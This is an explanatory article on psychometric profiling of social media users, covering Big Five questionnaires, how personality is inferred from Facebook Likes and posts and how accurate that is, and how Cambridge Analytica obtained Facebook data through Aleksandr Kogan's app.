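# Psychometric profiling of social media users and the privacy backlash after Cambridge Analytica

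## What is psychometric profiling, and how did it reach social media?

Psychometric profiling means estimating a person's psychological traits from data. The data may be answers to a questionnaire, which psychologists have used to measure personality for about a century. It may also be traces of ordinary life online, such as the pages someone Likes on Facebook, their posts, their photographs and their contacts, which researchers call a digital footprint. Tactical Tech's 2018 explainer, *Psychometric Profiling*, describes how academics developed the technique and advertisers and political strategists then adopted it. Marketers use the word "psychographic" for much the same thing.

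Most people first heard of psychometric profiling in March 2018, when the press reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used personality models drawing on data from tens of millions of Facebook profiles. By then, computer scientists had been estimating personality from text for more than ten years. Personality questionnaires are older still. Psychologists in the United States developed an early one during the First World War to screen recruits for the risk of shell shock.

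### Traits and the Big Five

A personality trait is a lasting tendency in how someone thinks, feels and behaves. *On Text-based Personality Computing* (Fang, Giachanou and colleagues, 2022) quotes the American Psychological Association's dictionary, which describes traits as "relatively stable, consistent, and enduring internal characteristics" inferred from a pattern of behaviour, attitudes, feelings and habits. Stability separates a trait from a passing state, so an introvert may be lively for an evening among friends and still be an introvert. Nobody can observe a trait directly, so every personality score is an estimate, whether it comes from a questionnaire or a computer.

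The standard model of personality in academic psychology is the Big Five. It grew out of a hunch that people will have coined a word for any important difference between them. Several research groups collected English words that describe people, asked volunteers to rate how well each word fitted them, and looked for words whose ratings rose and fell together. They repeatedly found five clusters, which psychologists named openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each is a continuous scale from very low to very high.

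The statements in a common questionnaire describe each trait in everyday terms. Someone high in openness has a vivid imagination. A conscientious person gets the chores done right away. An extravert starts conversations, an agreeable person makes time for others, and a person high in neuroticism gets stressed easily.

*Act frequency signatures of the Big Five* (Chapman and Goldberg, 2017) compared people's trait scores with how often they reported doing each of several hundred ordinary things. Some links were obvious, such as the one between procrastination and low conscientiousness. But no theory would have predicted others, such as the links between extraversion and telling dirty jokes, and between agreeableness and singing in the shower. Unexpected links like these are useful to a profiler because a computer can find correlates of a trait without a theory of why they exist.

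Later studies of several languages suggested that the model is missing a sixth dimension, honesty and humility, and some researchers find little support for openness as a distinct trait in parts of Asia. The model is still the most widely accepted description of personality, and nearly all the research on social media profiling uses either it or the Myers-Briggs types.

### How a questionnaire produces a score

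The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP) is a public-domain collection of questionnaire statements. Its 50-item Big Five questionnaire has ten statements for each trait. Respondents rate how accurately each statement describes them on a five-step scale from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate". A rating of "very accurate" scores five points if the statement indicates the trait and one point if it indicates the opposite. The score for each trait is the sum of the points for its ten statements.

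Here is how an imaginary respondent might come out on extraversion:

| Statement | Points towards extraversion? | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Am the life of the party | Yes | Moderately inaccurate | 2 |
| Feel comfortable around people | Yes | Moderately accurate | 4 |
| Start conversations | Yes | Moderately accurate | 4 |
| Talk to a lot of different people at parties | Yes | Neither | 3 |
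| Don't mind being the center of attention | Yes | Moderately inaccurate | 2 |
| Don't talk a lot | No | Very inaccurate | 5 |
| Keep in the background | No | Neither | 3 |
| Have little to say | No | Very inaccurate | 5 |
| Don't like to draw attention to myself | No | Moderately accurate | 2 |
| Am quiet around strangers | No | Moderately accurate | 2 |
| **Total** | | | **32** |

Totals can range from 10 to 50. Extraversion has no natural unit, so a total of 32 only has meaning in comparison with the totals of other people who answered the same statements.

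Researchers pair such a score with the same person's digital footprint and use it as a personality label. They train a profiling model on some of these labels and test it by comparing its estimates with labels it has not seen. "Accurate" in this field therefore nearly always means "close to the questionnaire score", and the quality of the questionnaire limits what anyone can claim for the model.

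Psychologists judge a questionnaire by its reliability and validity. Reliability is the extent to which it gives the same result under the same conditions. Random error lowers reliability, as when someone misreads a statement on the second attempt and their score shifts. Validity is the extent to which the questionnaire measures what it is supposed to measure. A statement that is meant to measure neuroticism but really measures something else will distort everybody's score, even if people answer it consistently. Self-flattery also threatens validity, because people who take personality tests often try to present themselves in a good light. Careful test-makers check for these problems before releasing a questionnaire. Soto and John, for instance, ran three studies to build and check the BFI-2, a modern Big Five questionnaire, and compared its scores with reports from the respondents' peers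 as well as from the respondents themselves.

The computer scientists who use the labels have been less careful. Fang and colleagues reviewed 60 papers on estimating personality from text and found none that dealt with error in the questionnaire scores. Of the 41 papers that used an existing test, nine did not name it and only four reported how reliable or valid it was. Errors in the labels are likely to carry over into the model's estimates.

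These comparisons usually use the correlation, written *r*, which runs from -1 to 1 and describes how closely two measures move together. At 1, they rise together in an exact straight-line relationship; at 0, they have no straight-line relationship; and at -1, one falls in an exact straight-line relationship as the other rises. Correlations between traits and single everyday behaviours are modest. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* cites work by Elleman and colleagues, who identified the ten behaviours, out of 200, that correlated most strongly with each trait. Those ten correlations averaged 0.36 for extraversion and only 0.18 for emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism.

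If both measures follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.36, a person above the midpoint on one has about a 62 percent chance of being above the midpoint on the other, compared with 50 percent if the measures were unrelated. At a correlation of 0.18, the chance is about 56 percent. A correlation of this size can be valuable to someone dealing with a million people at once but nearly useless for learning about any one of them.

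### The Myers-Briggs types

The best-known personality test outside universities is the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, or MBTI. It assigns people one side of each of four pairs (extraversion or introversion, sensing or intuition, thinking or feeling, judging or perceiving), which makes 16 types, each with a four-letter code such as INFP. This sorting loses information, because two people just either side of the line between introvert and extravert get different letters although they hardly differ, while a mild introvert and an extreme one get the same letter. The test also has weak scientific support because it came from Carl Jung's theories, whereas the Big Five came from large-scale analysis of how people describe themselves and one another.

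Researchers still use the MBTI, which appeared in 14 of the 60 papers that Fang and colleagues reviewed, compared with 45 for the Big Five. *Twenty Years of Personality Computing* (2025), a survey of the field, attributes this to labels that are easy to get and categories that suit the many algorithms that sort things into classes. People post their MBTI types online voluntarily, so researchers can collect labels without testing anyone. Gjurković (2025), in *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media*, describes PANDORA, a dataset that draws on such posts. It contains 17 million comments by more than 10,000 Reddit users and combines MBTI types with Big Five scores.

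### From student essays to Facebook quizzes

Efforts to infer personality by computer began with student essays. In the 1990s, the psychologists Pennebaker and King had students write down whatever came to mind for 20 minutes and fill in a Big Five questionnaire. They ran the essays through a program that counts words by category, such as pronouns or words for negative emotions. *Using Linguistic Cues for the Automatic Recognition of Personality* (Mairesse, Walker and colleagues, 2007) reports that students who scored high on neuroticism used "I", "me" and words for negative emotions more often. Agreeable students wrote more about positive emotions, and students high in openness preferred longer words. The correlations were small but too consistent to be due to chance. Pennebaker and King published the results in 1999, and the students' essays became the standard test material for the next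 decade.

In *Lexical Predictors of Personality Type*, Argamon, Dhawle and colleagues (2005) used the same essays to move from correlations across a group to predictions about individuals. They trained a program to classify each essay's writer as high or low in extraversion, and did the same for neuroticism. The program was right about 58 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. The researchers had made the task easier by removing the middle third of the students, who are the hardest to classify. Two years later, Mairesse and colleagues tested a similar program on all the essays, and it was right 55 percent of the time for extraversion and 57 percent for emotional stability.

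These programs analyzed essays that students had written for psychologists. Oberlander and Nowson (2006), in *Whose thumb is it anyway?*, instead studied text that people had published for their own reasons. They recruited 71 bloggers, each of whom completed a questionnaire and submitted a month of posts. Their models placed up to 93 percent of the bloggers on the correct side of the average for a trait. But the sample was small, and the researchers warned that their best figures probably reflected quirks of these particular bloggers. When they tried their models on a different set of blogs, accuracy fell to between 55 and 65 percent.

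Researchers lacked participants. They could find any amount of text on the web, but almost none of it was labeled with the writer's personality. To get each label, they had to persuade someone to fill out a questionnaire.

Facebook unintentionally removed the obstacle. On 24 May 2007 it opened its site to programs by outside developers, with 85 applications available on the first day (Facebook, 2007). These applications could draw on a user's profile and connections through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software read a platform's data. They could also spread among friends, who might see a notice in their News Feed when someone added an application. Facebook told developers on its blog that applications could be "virally engineered" to reach millions of users.

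Personality quizzes suited this arrangement well. People enjoy reading about themselves, so many answered the questions just to see their scores, and many passed the quiz on to friends to compare results. The same screen could ask for permission to copy the user's profile. *Facebook as a Research Tool for the Social Sciences* (Kosinski, Matz and colleagues, 2015) describes myPersonality, which a psychology graduate named David Stillwell launched in the summer of 2007, as the first application of its type on Facebook. More than six million people took its tests. The paper reports that about 30 percent of them also agreed to share their profile data, while the *myPersonality Project website* (Stillwell and Kosinski, 2015) gives 40 percent. Either figure means roughly two million people or more, compared with the 71 bloggers.

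The sample was also skewed, because a quiz that spreads from friend to friend over-represents people with many friends and tends to reach people who resemble the first to take it. Kosinski and colleagues concede this but point out that psychologists had long relied on whichever undergraduates were available, who are hardly more representative. The sample was still a huge advance for training models, because it linked questionnaire scores to the same people's digital footprints on a large scale for the first time.

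### Collecting, inferring and targeting

With enough such pairs, a researcher can fit a model that estimates the score from the footprint, then apply it to people who have never answered a questionnaire. This step turned a research method into a public concern, and people discussing it often treat three separate acts as one.

Collecting means obtaining data such as Likes, posts and quiz answers. Inferring means computing a trait from that data. Targeting means using the trait to choose whom to address or what to tell them. Tactical Tech calls all three psychometric profiling, which is a reasonable description of what a campaign might do from start to finish, but each act can happen without the next. An application may store a user's Likes for years without anyone computing anything from them. A psychologist may estimate the neuroticism of thousands of people and publish an average without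 ever sending any of them a message. Targeting also doesn't require a personality estimate, since an advertiser on Facebook could pick people who like running, or people of a certain age in a certain town.

People who take a personality quiz at least know that there is a quiz, whereas inferring personality from their data requires nothing from them once the data are available. Stillwell and Kosinski note that every Facebook user's page Likes were publicly available in 2013. Anyone with a working model could therefore have estimated a stranger's personality without the stranger knowing.

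Evidence about one act therefore proves little about the others. A company could hold millions of profiles and still estimate personality poorly, and even good estimates might not lead to messages that change anyone's mind. For this reason, the later sections discuss the three acts separately, starting with inference.

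## How is personality computed from Likes and posts, and how accurate is it?

The best-known method of inferring personality from Facebook uses only Likes, which people click to show that they approve of a band, a brand, a film or a joke. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) tested the method on 58,466 American volunteers from myPersonality, using statistics that were already standard.

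### From a table of Likes to a personality score

The researchers began with a table that had a row for each user and a column for each of 55,814 pages. A cell contained 1 if the user had Liked the page and 0 otherwise. About ten million cells, or 0.3 percent of the table, contained a 1.

Learning directly from a table like that is hard because a formula with a separate weight for every page would have almost as many weights as there were people. It could match the known personality scores almost perfectly by fitting coincidences in the data, then fail on anybody new. Kosinski and colleagues therefore condensed the table with singular value decomposition, a technique from linear algebra. It finds weighted combinations of pages, called components, that reproduce as much of the table as possible with few numbers. Pages that the same people tend to Like get large weights in the same component.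 The researchers kept the top 100 components, which reduced each user's Likes to 100 numbers.

Next came a linear regression on the questionnaire scores:

estimated score = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

Each C is the user's value on one component, and the researchers fit α and the βs to bring the estimates as close as possible to the real scores. For yes-or-no attributes, they used logistic regression, which gives a probability instead of a score.

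Finally, they tested the formula on people it had not been fitted to. They divided the volunteers into ten groups, fitted the regression on nine, estimated the scores of the tenth, and repeated this until they had estimated every group's scores. The accuracy they reported is the correlation between those estimates and the questionnaire scores.

A toy example with five users and four pages shows the arithmetic. Its details are invented, except that fans of Salvador Dalí and of meditation did tend to score high on openness, according to a PsyPost article about later work with myPersonality data.

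| User | Salvador Dalí | Meditation | Football | Trucks | C₁ | C₂ | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.40 | 0 | 44 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.40 | 0 | 40 |
| Cleo | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.79 | 0 | 37 |
| Dan | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.38 | 24 |
| Ed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.85 | 27 |

Singular value decomposition gives a first component with weights of 0.788 for Dalí and 0.615 for meditation, and a second with weights of 0.851 for football and 0.526 for trucks. Ana Likes both of the first two pages, so her value on C₁ is 0.788 + 0.615, or 1.40. The regression then gives:

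estimated openness = 31.1 + 7.7 × C₁ − 5.1 × C₂

Suppose a new user, Fay, has Liked only meditation. Nobody in the table has that pattern, but the component links meditation to Dalí because Ana and Ben Liked both. Fay's C₁ is 0.615, so her estimated openness is 31.1 + 7.7 × 0.615, or about 36. If she takes the questionnaire and scores 31, the estimate is five points too high. In the real study, the researchers made this comparison for tens of thousands of people.

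### What the Likes gave away

Kosinski and colleagues had personality scores for 54,373 people from a 20-item questionnaire. They took gender and political views from Facebook profiles and sexual orientation from the "Interested in" field. They determined ethnicity by looking at the profile pictures of 7,000 users.

They reported accuracy as a correlation for traits and as a percentage for attributes with two categories. The percentage is the chance that the model correctly ranks two people, one from each category; random guessing would give 50 percent. To compare the two measures, one can convert a correlation into the chance that the model correctly ranks a random person from above the average on a trait and another from below it. For bell-shaped scores, this chance is 1/2 + (2/π) × arcsin(*r*/√2), which gives the trait percentages below. The correlations for agreeableness, neuroticism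 and conscientiousness are as listed in *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits via Facebook Data Mining* (Marengo and Montag, 2020).

| Attribute | Correlation | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| African American or white | | 95% |
| Gender | | 93% |
| Gay or straight, men | | 88% |
| Democrat or Republican | | 85% |
| Christian or Muslim | | 82% |
| Gay or straight, women | | 75% |
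| Openness | 0.43 | about 70% |
| Extraversion | 0.40 | about 68% |
| Agreeableness | 0.30 | about 64% |
| Neuroticism | 0.30 | about 64% |
| Conscientiousness | 0.29 | about 63% |
| Parents separated before the user was 21 | | 60% |

Personality was thus among the harder things to infer. Likes were much better at revealing a person's party than how conscientious they were.

Even the high percentages overstate how well the model identifies people in a rare category. In the sample, 43 of every thousand men (4.3 percent) counted as gay. If the model's scores form bell curves of equal width for gay and straight men, and the cut-off makes errors equally common in both groups, a model that scores 88 percent on the pair test would flag about 34 of the 43 gay men and about 194 of the 957 straight men. Roughly 85 percent of the men it flagged would be straight.

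Few of the useful Likes were obviously related to the traits they predicted. Fewer than 5 percent of the users labelled as gay had Liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied on weaker but more popular signals, such as Likes for Britney Spears and *Desperate Housewives*. Likes for thunderstorms, science and curly fries were among the best predictors of high intelligence. People who Liked Hello Kitty tended to be high on openness and low on conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability. Each Like is only weakly informative, so the accuracy comes from combining many of them. In a subsample of 500 people with at least 300 Likes each, predictions from even one random Like were better than guessing, and each further Like improved them less than the one before.

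### Computers against friends and spouses

Two years later, Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell published *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015). They studied 86,220 volunteers who had completed a 100-item questionnaire. A computer estimated the volunteers' traits from Likes, and Facebook friends rated some of the same volunteers on a ten-item questionnaire. The computer's estimates had an average correlation of 0.56 with the volunteers' own answers, compared with 0.49 for the friends' ratings.

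In a comparison that became famous, the University of Cambridge reported that the computer needed ten Likes to judge someone's personality better than a work colleague could, 70 to beat a friend or roommate, 150 to beat a parent or sibling and 300 to beat a spouse. The average Facebook user had about 227 Likes, enough for the computer to beat a parent or sibling but not a spouse.

As is usual in this field, "more accurate" here means closer to what people said about themselves. If someone says they are easygoing and everyone around them disagrees, a prediction that they are easygoing counts as accurate. The computer also had an advantage over friends, because the researchers had trained it on thousands of the same kind of self-ratings it was predicting, whereas a friend answered ten questions with no training. Colleagues and spouses were not in the experiment, so the researchers took those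 benchmarks from an earlier meta-analysis, which pooled the results of many studies. To make the two comparable, they adjusted their own correlations upwards for error in the questionnaires. Marengo and Montag list lower correlations for the 2015 study, from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.51 for openness.

"Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans" addresses the complaint about self-ratings by also testing the computer's estimates against outcomes such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health. For some of these, the estimates were better predictors than the volunteers' own questionnaire scores. This is good evidence that the estimates contain information the questionnaire scores don't, but weaker evidence that the extra information is about personality, because someone who Likes a brand of vodka and a senator has directly revealed something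 about their drinking and politics.

Human judges also do better in the wider literature. *Digital data and personality* (2024), a pair of meta-analyses, found that their ratings correlated with self-reports at between 0.38 for neuroticism and 0.57 for openness, while computer predictions averaged 0.30. These figures come from different studies of different people, so the comparison is not like for like, but they suggest that the 2015 result describes one model with unusually good data and that computers are not better judges of personality in general.

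### Reading posts instead of Likes

Personality can also be computed from posts. In the older approach, researchers decide in advance which words count towards a trait and how much weight each carries. As Fang and colleagues describe it, the program matches this list against a person's text and combines the weights of the words it finds. If "party" were worth two points towards extraversion and "alone" minus one, a month of posts containing "party" three times and "alone" once would score five. The score is easy to trace back to the words that produced it, but a fixed list misses slang and misspellings, and it gives "party" the same weight in "birthday party" as in "Labour Party".

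The open-vocabulary approach starts from the posts themselves. A computer counts every word and short phrase, groups words that tend to occur together into topics, and uses data from people with known personality scores to find which words, phrases and topics go with each trait. PsyPost's examples for extraversion are "partying" and "weekends". A psychologist might have listed those words anyway, but the method can also find signals that nobody would have thought of.

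Schwartz and colleagues introduced this approach to personality research on a large scale in 2013, also using myPersonality data. Marengo and Montag list the 2013 study's correlations as 0.42 for openness, 0.38 for extraversion, 0.35 for conscientiousness, and 0.31 for agreeableness and neuroticism. Two years later, Park and colleagues reached correlations between 0.35 and 0.43. These results are close to those from Likes. Marengo and Montag also compared studies that used Likes or language with studies that did not, and found that neither source made a significant difference, though combining several kinds of data did. A later section covers language models, which have since changed how computers read text.

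### What a correlation of 0.4 means for one person

Most of these results lie around 0.3 or 0.4, which is respectable in personality psychology, where few things predict anything very well.

The last section's figure of 62 percent for a correlation of 0.36 is one case of a general rule. If the estimates and the questionnaire scores both follow a bell curve and correlate at *r*, the chance of placing someone on the correct side of the average is:

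1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

The formula comes from geometry. The estimate and the real score can be drawn as two directions on a flat sheet, separated by an angle whose cosine is *r*. Each person is a point scattered around the centre, equally likely to lie in any direction. The estimate and the score put a person on opposite sides of the average only if the point falls in one of two opposite wedges, each as wide as the angle between the two directions. The wedges cover half the sheet when *r* is 0, because the angle is then a right angle, and they shrink towards nothing as *r* approaches 1.

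At *r* = 0.4, the model has a 63 percent chance of placing a person on the correct side of the average for one trait, against 50 percent for a coin toss. If the five traits were independent and the model reached 0.4 on every one, it would get all five right about 10 percent of the time (0.63⁵), against 3 percent for coin tosses. With the actual correlations from the 2013 study, the figure is about 9 percent, so the full profile would put roughly ten people out of eleven on the wrong side of the average for at least one trait.

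A correlation of 0.40 reduces prediction errors only slightly. *Toward Psychoinformatics* notes that it corresponds to 16 percent of shared variance (0.40 squared). If extraversion totals typically differ from the average by 8 points, then guessing the average for everyone gives a typical error of 8 points. Using the model would reduce that error to 7.3 points.

An advertiser doesn't have to classify everyone, though. If a company selects only the tenth of users with the highest estimated extraversion, about 77 percent of them will really be above average, again assuming bell curves and a correlation of 0.4. That is accurate enough for a company that only wants a better audience than a random one, but not for an employer deciding whether to hire one of them.

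### How well the results hold up across studies

Three meta-analyses of the published results found similar average correlations. *Predicting the Big 5 personality traits from digital footprints on social media* (Azucar, Marengo and Settanni, 2018) found averages from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. Some of the studies it pooled only related a single indicator, such as number of friends, to personality. Marengo and Montag included only studies that built a predictive model from Facebook data, and found an average of 0.34 across 23 studies, with a margin of error from 0.26 to 0.43. They concluded that the estimates might be useful for groups but not for assessing individuals. *Digital data and personality* pooled 534 results from 42 studies and found an average of 0.30.

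This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because 17 of the 23 studies Marengo and Montag examined used the same dataset, myPersonality. Repeating an analysis on the same volunteers can show that the results don't depend on one team's code, but not that the method works on other people.

Some published accuracy figures are also implausibly high. Marengo and Montag's list includes a study of 250 Facebook users by Markovikj and colleagues that reported correlations from 0.59 to 0.71, well above those of any study with tens of thousands of users. It did not test its model on people whose data had not been used to build it. Novikov, Mararitsa and Nozdrachev (2021), in *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment*, looked for this problem in 220 papers on predicting personality from digital records. Only 44 clearly followed the careful practice of using one group of people to fit the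 model, a second to choose between versions of it, and a third, untouched until the end, to measure its accuracy. One of the 220 papers reported perfect classification on three of the five traits, which is hard to believe because people's scores vary when they take the same questionnaire twice.

Novikov and colleagues put the credible upper limit for careful studies at a correlation of 0.42 to 0.48, depending on the trait. Two different Big Five questionnaires usually correlate at 0.6 to 0.9 on the same trait. An estimate from Likes or posts is therefore a much poorer substitute for a questionnaire than another questionnaire is.

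### Do the estimates measure personality?

A model's personality scores can match questionnaire scores for reasons that have little to do with the trait. Critics have raised three main doubts, and defenders have responded to each.

Errors in personality labels carry over into models trained on them. Fang and colleagues cite work by Akrami and colleagues, whose models did better on small datasets with accurate labels than on large ones with poor labels.

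However, random error also lowers the correlation that even a perfect model could reach, so the published figures may understate how well the estimates follow the underlying trait. In the 2013 study, people who took the openness questions twice got scores that correlated at only 0.50. A model that measured everyone's true openness perfectly would therefore correlate with the scores at about 0.71, the square root of 0.50. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.43 by that ceiling suggests a correlation of about 0.6 with the trait itself. Kosinski and colleagues similarly wrote that Likes were roughly as informative about openness as the personality test. But this similarity reflects the test's low reliability as much as the accuracy of the Likes. The questionnaire was very short, and Novikov and colleagues cite retest correlations of 0.67 to 0.85 for Big Five questionnaires generally. On the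 other four traits, the Likes-based estimates correlated with the scores only about half as strongly as the questionnaire correlated with itself on a retest.

The correction works only for random error. If people consistently describe themselves too favorably, the model will reproduce that bias, and more data won't remove it.

Age and gender are a more serious difficulty because they are related to personality but far easier to predict from a digital footprint. In the 2013 study, Likes predicted age at a correlation of 0.75. Gjurković's models, which used Reddit comments, identified gender with more than 90 percent accuracy and predicted age at correlations of up to 0.7, but reached correlations of only 0.2 to 0.4 for the Big Five. He gives the example of young people, who use more slang and shorter sentences. A model may score them as impulsive or low in conscientiousness because of this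 style, when it only reflects their age.

Suppose that women score half a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread) higher than men on average on some trait, in a sample with equal numbers of each. The predictions of a program that recognised gender perfectly and used no other information would correlate with the trait at about 0.24. That is not far below the 0.30 that the 2013 model achieved on agreeableness and neuroticism, even though the program would give every woman the same score.

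Personality does differ by age and gender, so a model can reasonably use both to predict it, and Marengo and Montag found that models with demographic information were more accurate. But this accuracy is weak evidence that a model has insight into someone's character, since marketers could already sort people by age and sex. Researchers would have to show that the inferred trait predicts something that age, gender and other known facts do not. Novikov and colleagues found no study among their 220 papers that had measured this.

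The estimated traits seem to be less distinct than real ones, since estimates of different traits correlate with one another more strongly than questionnaire scores do. In one study of software developers, two underlying dimensions accounted for 72 percent of the variation in all five estimated traits. A profile with five numbers may therefore contain only two or three numbers' worth of information. The 10 percent figure for getting all five traits right is also only a rough guide, because it assumed independence.

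Finally, the meaning of a Like can change. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues give the example of *Game of Thrones*. Liking it might have indicated introversion in 2011, when it appealed mainly to fantasy readers, but much less so once it became widely popular. A model trained in the early years would still give the Like the same weight as a sign of introversion. There is little direct evidence on how quickly Likes become less predictive, but text models lose accuracy when applied to a different kind of text. Novikov and colleagues describe an experiment in which An and Levitan trained one model on Facebook posts and another on transcribed speech, then tested each on the other's type of text. Accuracy fell from 67 to 60 percent in one case and from 61 to 53 percent in the other, which left the models at or only a little above chance.

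Retraining on fresh data, the obvious remedy, requires new volunteers who will both answer a questionnaire and share their digital footprints, and myPersonality stopped collecting data in 2012. Retraining would not help predict anything that varies from day to day. The 2013 model predicted satisfaction with life poorly, with a correlation of only 0.17. Kosinski and colleagues suggested that passing moods had affected the questionnaire scores, whereas Likes build up over a longer period and may be suitable only for predicting long-term happiness.

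The estimates still have some value, because they do better than chance on people the model has never seen, in too many studies to be an accident. These doubts are about what to call the thing being estimated and how much to rely on an estimate for any one person.

### The warning in the 2013 paper

Kosinski and colleagues warned that companies, governments or even Facebook friends could apply such a model to large numbers of people without their consent or knowledge. A gay man who avoided every gay page might still be identified from the music and television he Liked. The researchers added that even a wrong prediction could threaten "an individual's well-being, freedom, or even life". That risk matters all the more because many of the men flagged in the example above would be straight.

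Likes were still public when the paper came out. Stillwell and Kosinski later wrote on the myPersonality website that Facebook's science and legal teams reviewed the paper and sent them questions, and that the company made Likes private by default "soon after" the paper was published.

The 2013 paper supports the first half of that account, that Likes had been public, but the website describes Liking a page as "always a public action", while the paper describes Likes as public by default, which users can change. The evidence for the second half is the authors' own word. They give no date for the change and quote no announcement from Facebook, and even if the change came after the paper, the paper may not have caused it.

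Even if the change to a private default happened as described, it would have hidden Likes only from strangers who looked at a profile. Facebook, and any application with permission to read Likes, could still have seen them.

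## What did Cambridge Analytica do with Facebook data?

Less than a year after Kosinski and colleagues warned that companies could profile people without their knowledge, SCL Elections, a British political consultancy, approached their research group at the University of Cambridge. SCL part-owned Cambridge Analytica, an American firm formed in December 2013 to sell voter profiling and microtargeting (sending different messages to small groups chosen by their personal data). Alexander Nix ran both companies, which shared staff, and "Cambridge Analytica" became the usual name for the whole business.

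Two regulators later traced what happened to the data. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, set out its account in a legal complaint, *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019). Phillips's *Opinion of the Commission* explains that the FTC accepted the facts in the complaint because the company, by then bankrupt, never contested them. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018) and gave its final account in a letter to Parliament two years later. By then it had reviewed 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents, although some of the devices were damaged or encrypted (ICO, 2020).

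Much of the remaining detail comes from Aleksandr Kogan, the psychologist who collected the data. He gave evidence to a House of Commons committee in April 2018, when Facebook was publicly blaming him, so he had reason to play down his role and the value of his work.

### A refusal and a contract

Kogan ran a laboratory at Cambridge that studied kindness and well-being. Kogan (2018) says in *Written evidence submitted by Aleksandr Kogan* that a doctoral student introduced him in February 2014 to Christopher Wylie, who then represented SCL. When their conversations turned to personality and Facebook, Kogan introduced Wylie to David Stillwell, who owned the myPersonality data. Wylie wanted to acquire the dataset, and Stillwell considered the idea for a few months. He refused because he had told his users that he was collecting their data for academic purposes. Witnesses also told the ICO that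 he had refused.

Stillwell refused to share the dataset, but Kogan says that he, Stillwell and Kosinski then offered to make personality predictions for SCL from new data. Kogan would collect the data and run it through models the other two had already built. Kogan gave his side of the dispute in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018), testifying that the plan failed over money. Stillwell and Kosinski wanted $500,000 for the models, but SCL would pay only for collecting data, and the two turned down a compromise of $100,000. The head of their centre complained to the university about Kogan's conduct.

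Kogan took over the modelling himself. He incorporated a company, Global Science Research (GSR), on 29 May 2014, and Nix signed a contract with it on 4 June. GSR would collect Facebook data on people in 11 US states, compute personality scores for them and match them to voter records that SCL supplied. SCL would cover the costs, and GSR would keep the data as its reward. Kogan told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that he learned the necessary machine learning in a week, and that his former partners had been wrong to believe the models were worth more than the data.

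### The friend permission

Kogan had an old Facebook app, which SCL could not get for itself. He had created it in 2013 for his lab's academic studies. Facebook's original API let an app request data about the person who authorised it and that person's friends. An app could obtain a friend's name, gender, birthday, city and page Likes unless the friend had changed a privacy setting to prevent it. The friend did not have to install the app or click on anything.

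In April 2014 Facebook announced that it was ending the friend permission. New apps lost it at once, but existing apps kept it for another year. On 6 May Kogan asked Facebook to extend his access beyond that year for research. According to the ICO, Facebook refused because the request would breach its terms of service, but it let the app keep running for the rest of the year-long grace period. GSR collected its data that summer.

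Because of the friend permission, some 270,000 installations exposed the data of tens of millions of people. Kogan estimated that each person who authorised the app brought in 200 to 300 friends, which gives a total of 54 to 81 million before subtracting duplicates for friends shared by more than one user. More than 99 percent of the people in the data had therefore never used the app. Facebook counted only 1,040 users of the app in the UK (1,765 in another statement) but at least a million British people whose data the app had collected. Even with 300 friends each, the British users could account for only a third to a half of that million, so the rest were probably friends of users abroad.

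Facebook's written policy did not allow developers to use such data commercially. But Kogan testified that he could change the app's name, description and terms of service just by saving the changes. His new terms allowed GSR to sell the data and stayed up for at least a year and a half before Facebook objected. He conceded that his actions went against the policy's wording, but argued that Facebook did not really have a policy if nobody enforced it.

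### The paid survey

GSR paid to recruit its participants, though many people imagine that the data came from a viral quiz like myPersonality. Qualtrics, an American survey company, recruited the participants in four waves over the summer of 2014 for about three or four dollars each. Kogan put the total at about $800,000, while the FTC says only that it exceeded $500,000. Even at Kogan's figure, SCL paid less than three cents in recruitment costs for each of the 30 million Americans it eventually received data about.

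The survey asked participants about their personality and politics, and asked them to give the app access to their Facebook data. Half of them initially refused. Kogan and Cambridge Analytica then added the assurance that "we will NOT download your name or any other identifiable information". This was false, because the app collected each participant's Facebook User ID, a permanent number that leads to the person's profile. GSR's own terms of service, which participants could open through a link, listed names among the data it might collect.

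The app's three names have caused some confusion. It was the CPW Lab app during Kogan's academic work, the GSR App during the paid survey, and afterwards "thisisyourdigitallife", an unpaid quiz. By Kogan's account, a few hundred people used the quiz version and SCL received none of their data. The press and regulators still often use that name for the whole project.

Official accounts also differ on how much data the app took from the people who authorised it. The ICO includes timeline posts and private messages, whereas the FTC lists only the User ID, gender, birthdate, city, friends list and Likes. Kogan says he collected private messages only in a few of his earlier academic studies, from perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 participants, and told them so on the consent form.

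### From Likes to voter records

GSR trained a model on the participants' Likes and survey answers, much as in the 2013 study, and then applied it to their friends, who had not taken the survey. Kogan generally wanted at least ten Likes before he trusted a score.

Suppose a woman in Virginia took the survey, and her cousin in West Virginia was a Facebook friend who had Liked 40 pages. GSR would receive the cousin's name, birthday, city and Likes, and would estimate his personality from the Likes. It would then search the voter records for someone with the same name, date of birth and location. If it found him, it could attach the estimates to his voter ID and home address. SCL would receive his predicted personality, along with scores for which party he probably favoured and how often he voted. A campaign needed the match to know whose personality the scores described. The partners ran a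 small trial to check that matching worked before they paid for the full survey.

GSR delivered data on about 2.1 million voters in the autumn of 2014. Under a second agreement, in January 2015, SCL paid GSR £230,000 to add the other 39 states. The data eventually covered about 30 million people. In April SCL asked GSR which of these people had Liked any of about 500 pages it specified. The two companies stopped working together in May 2015.

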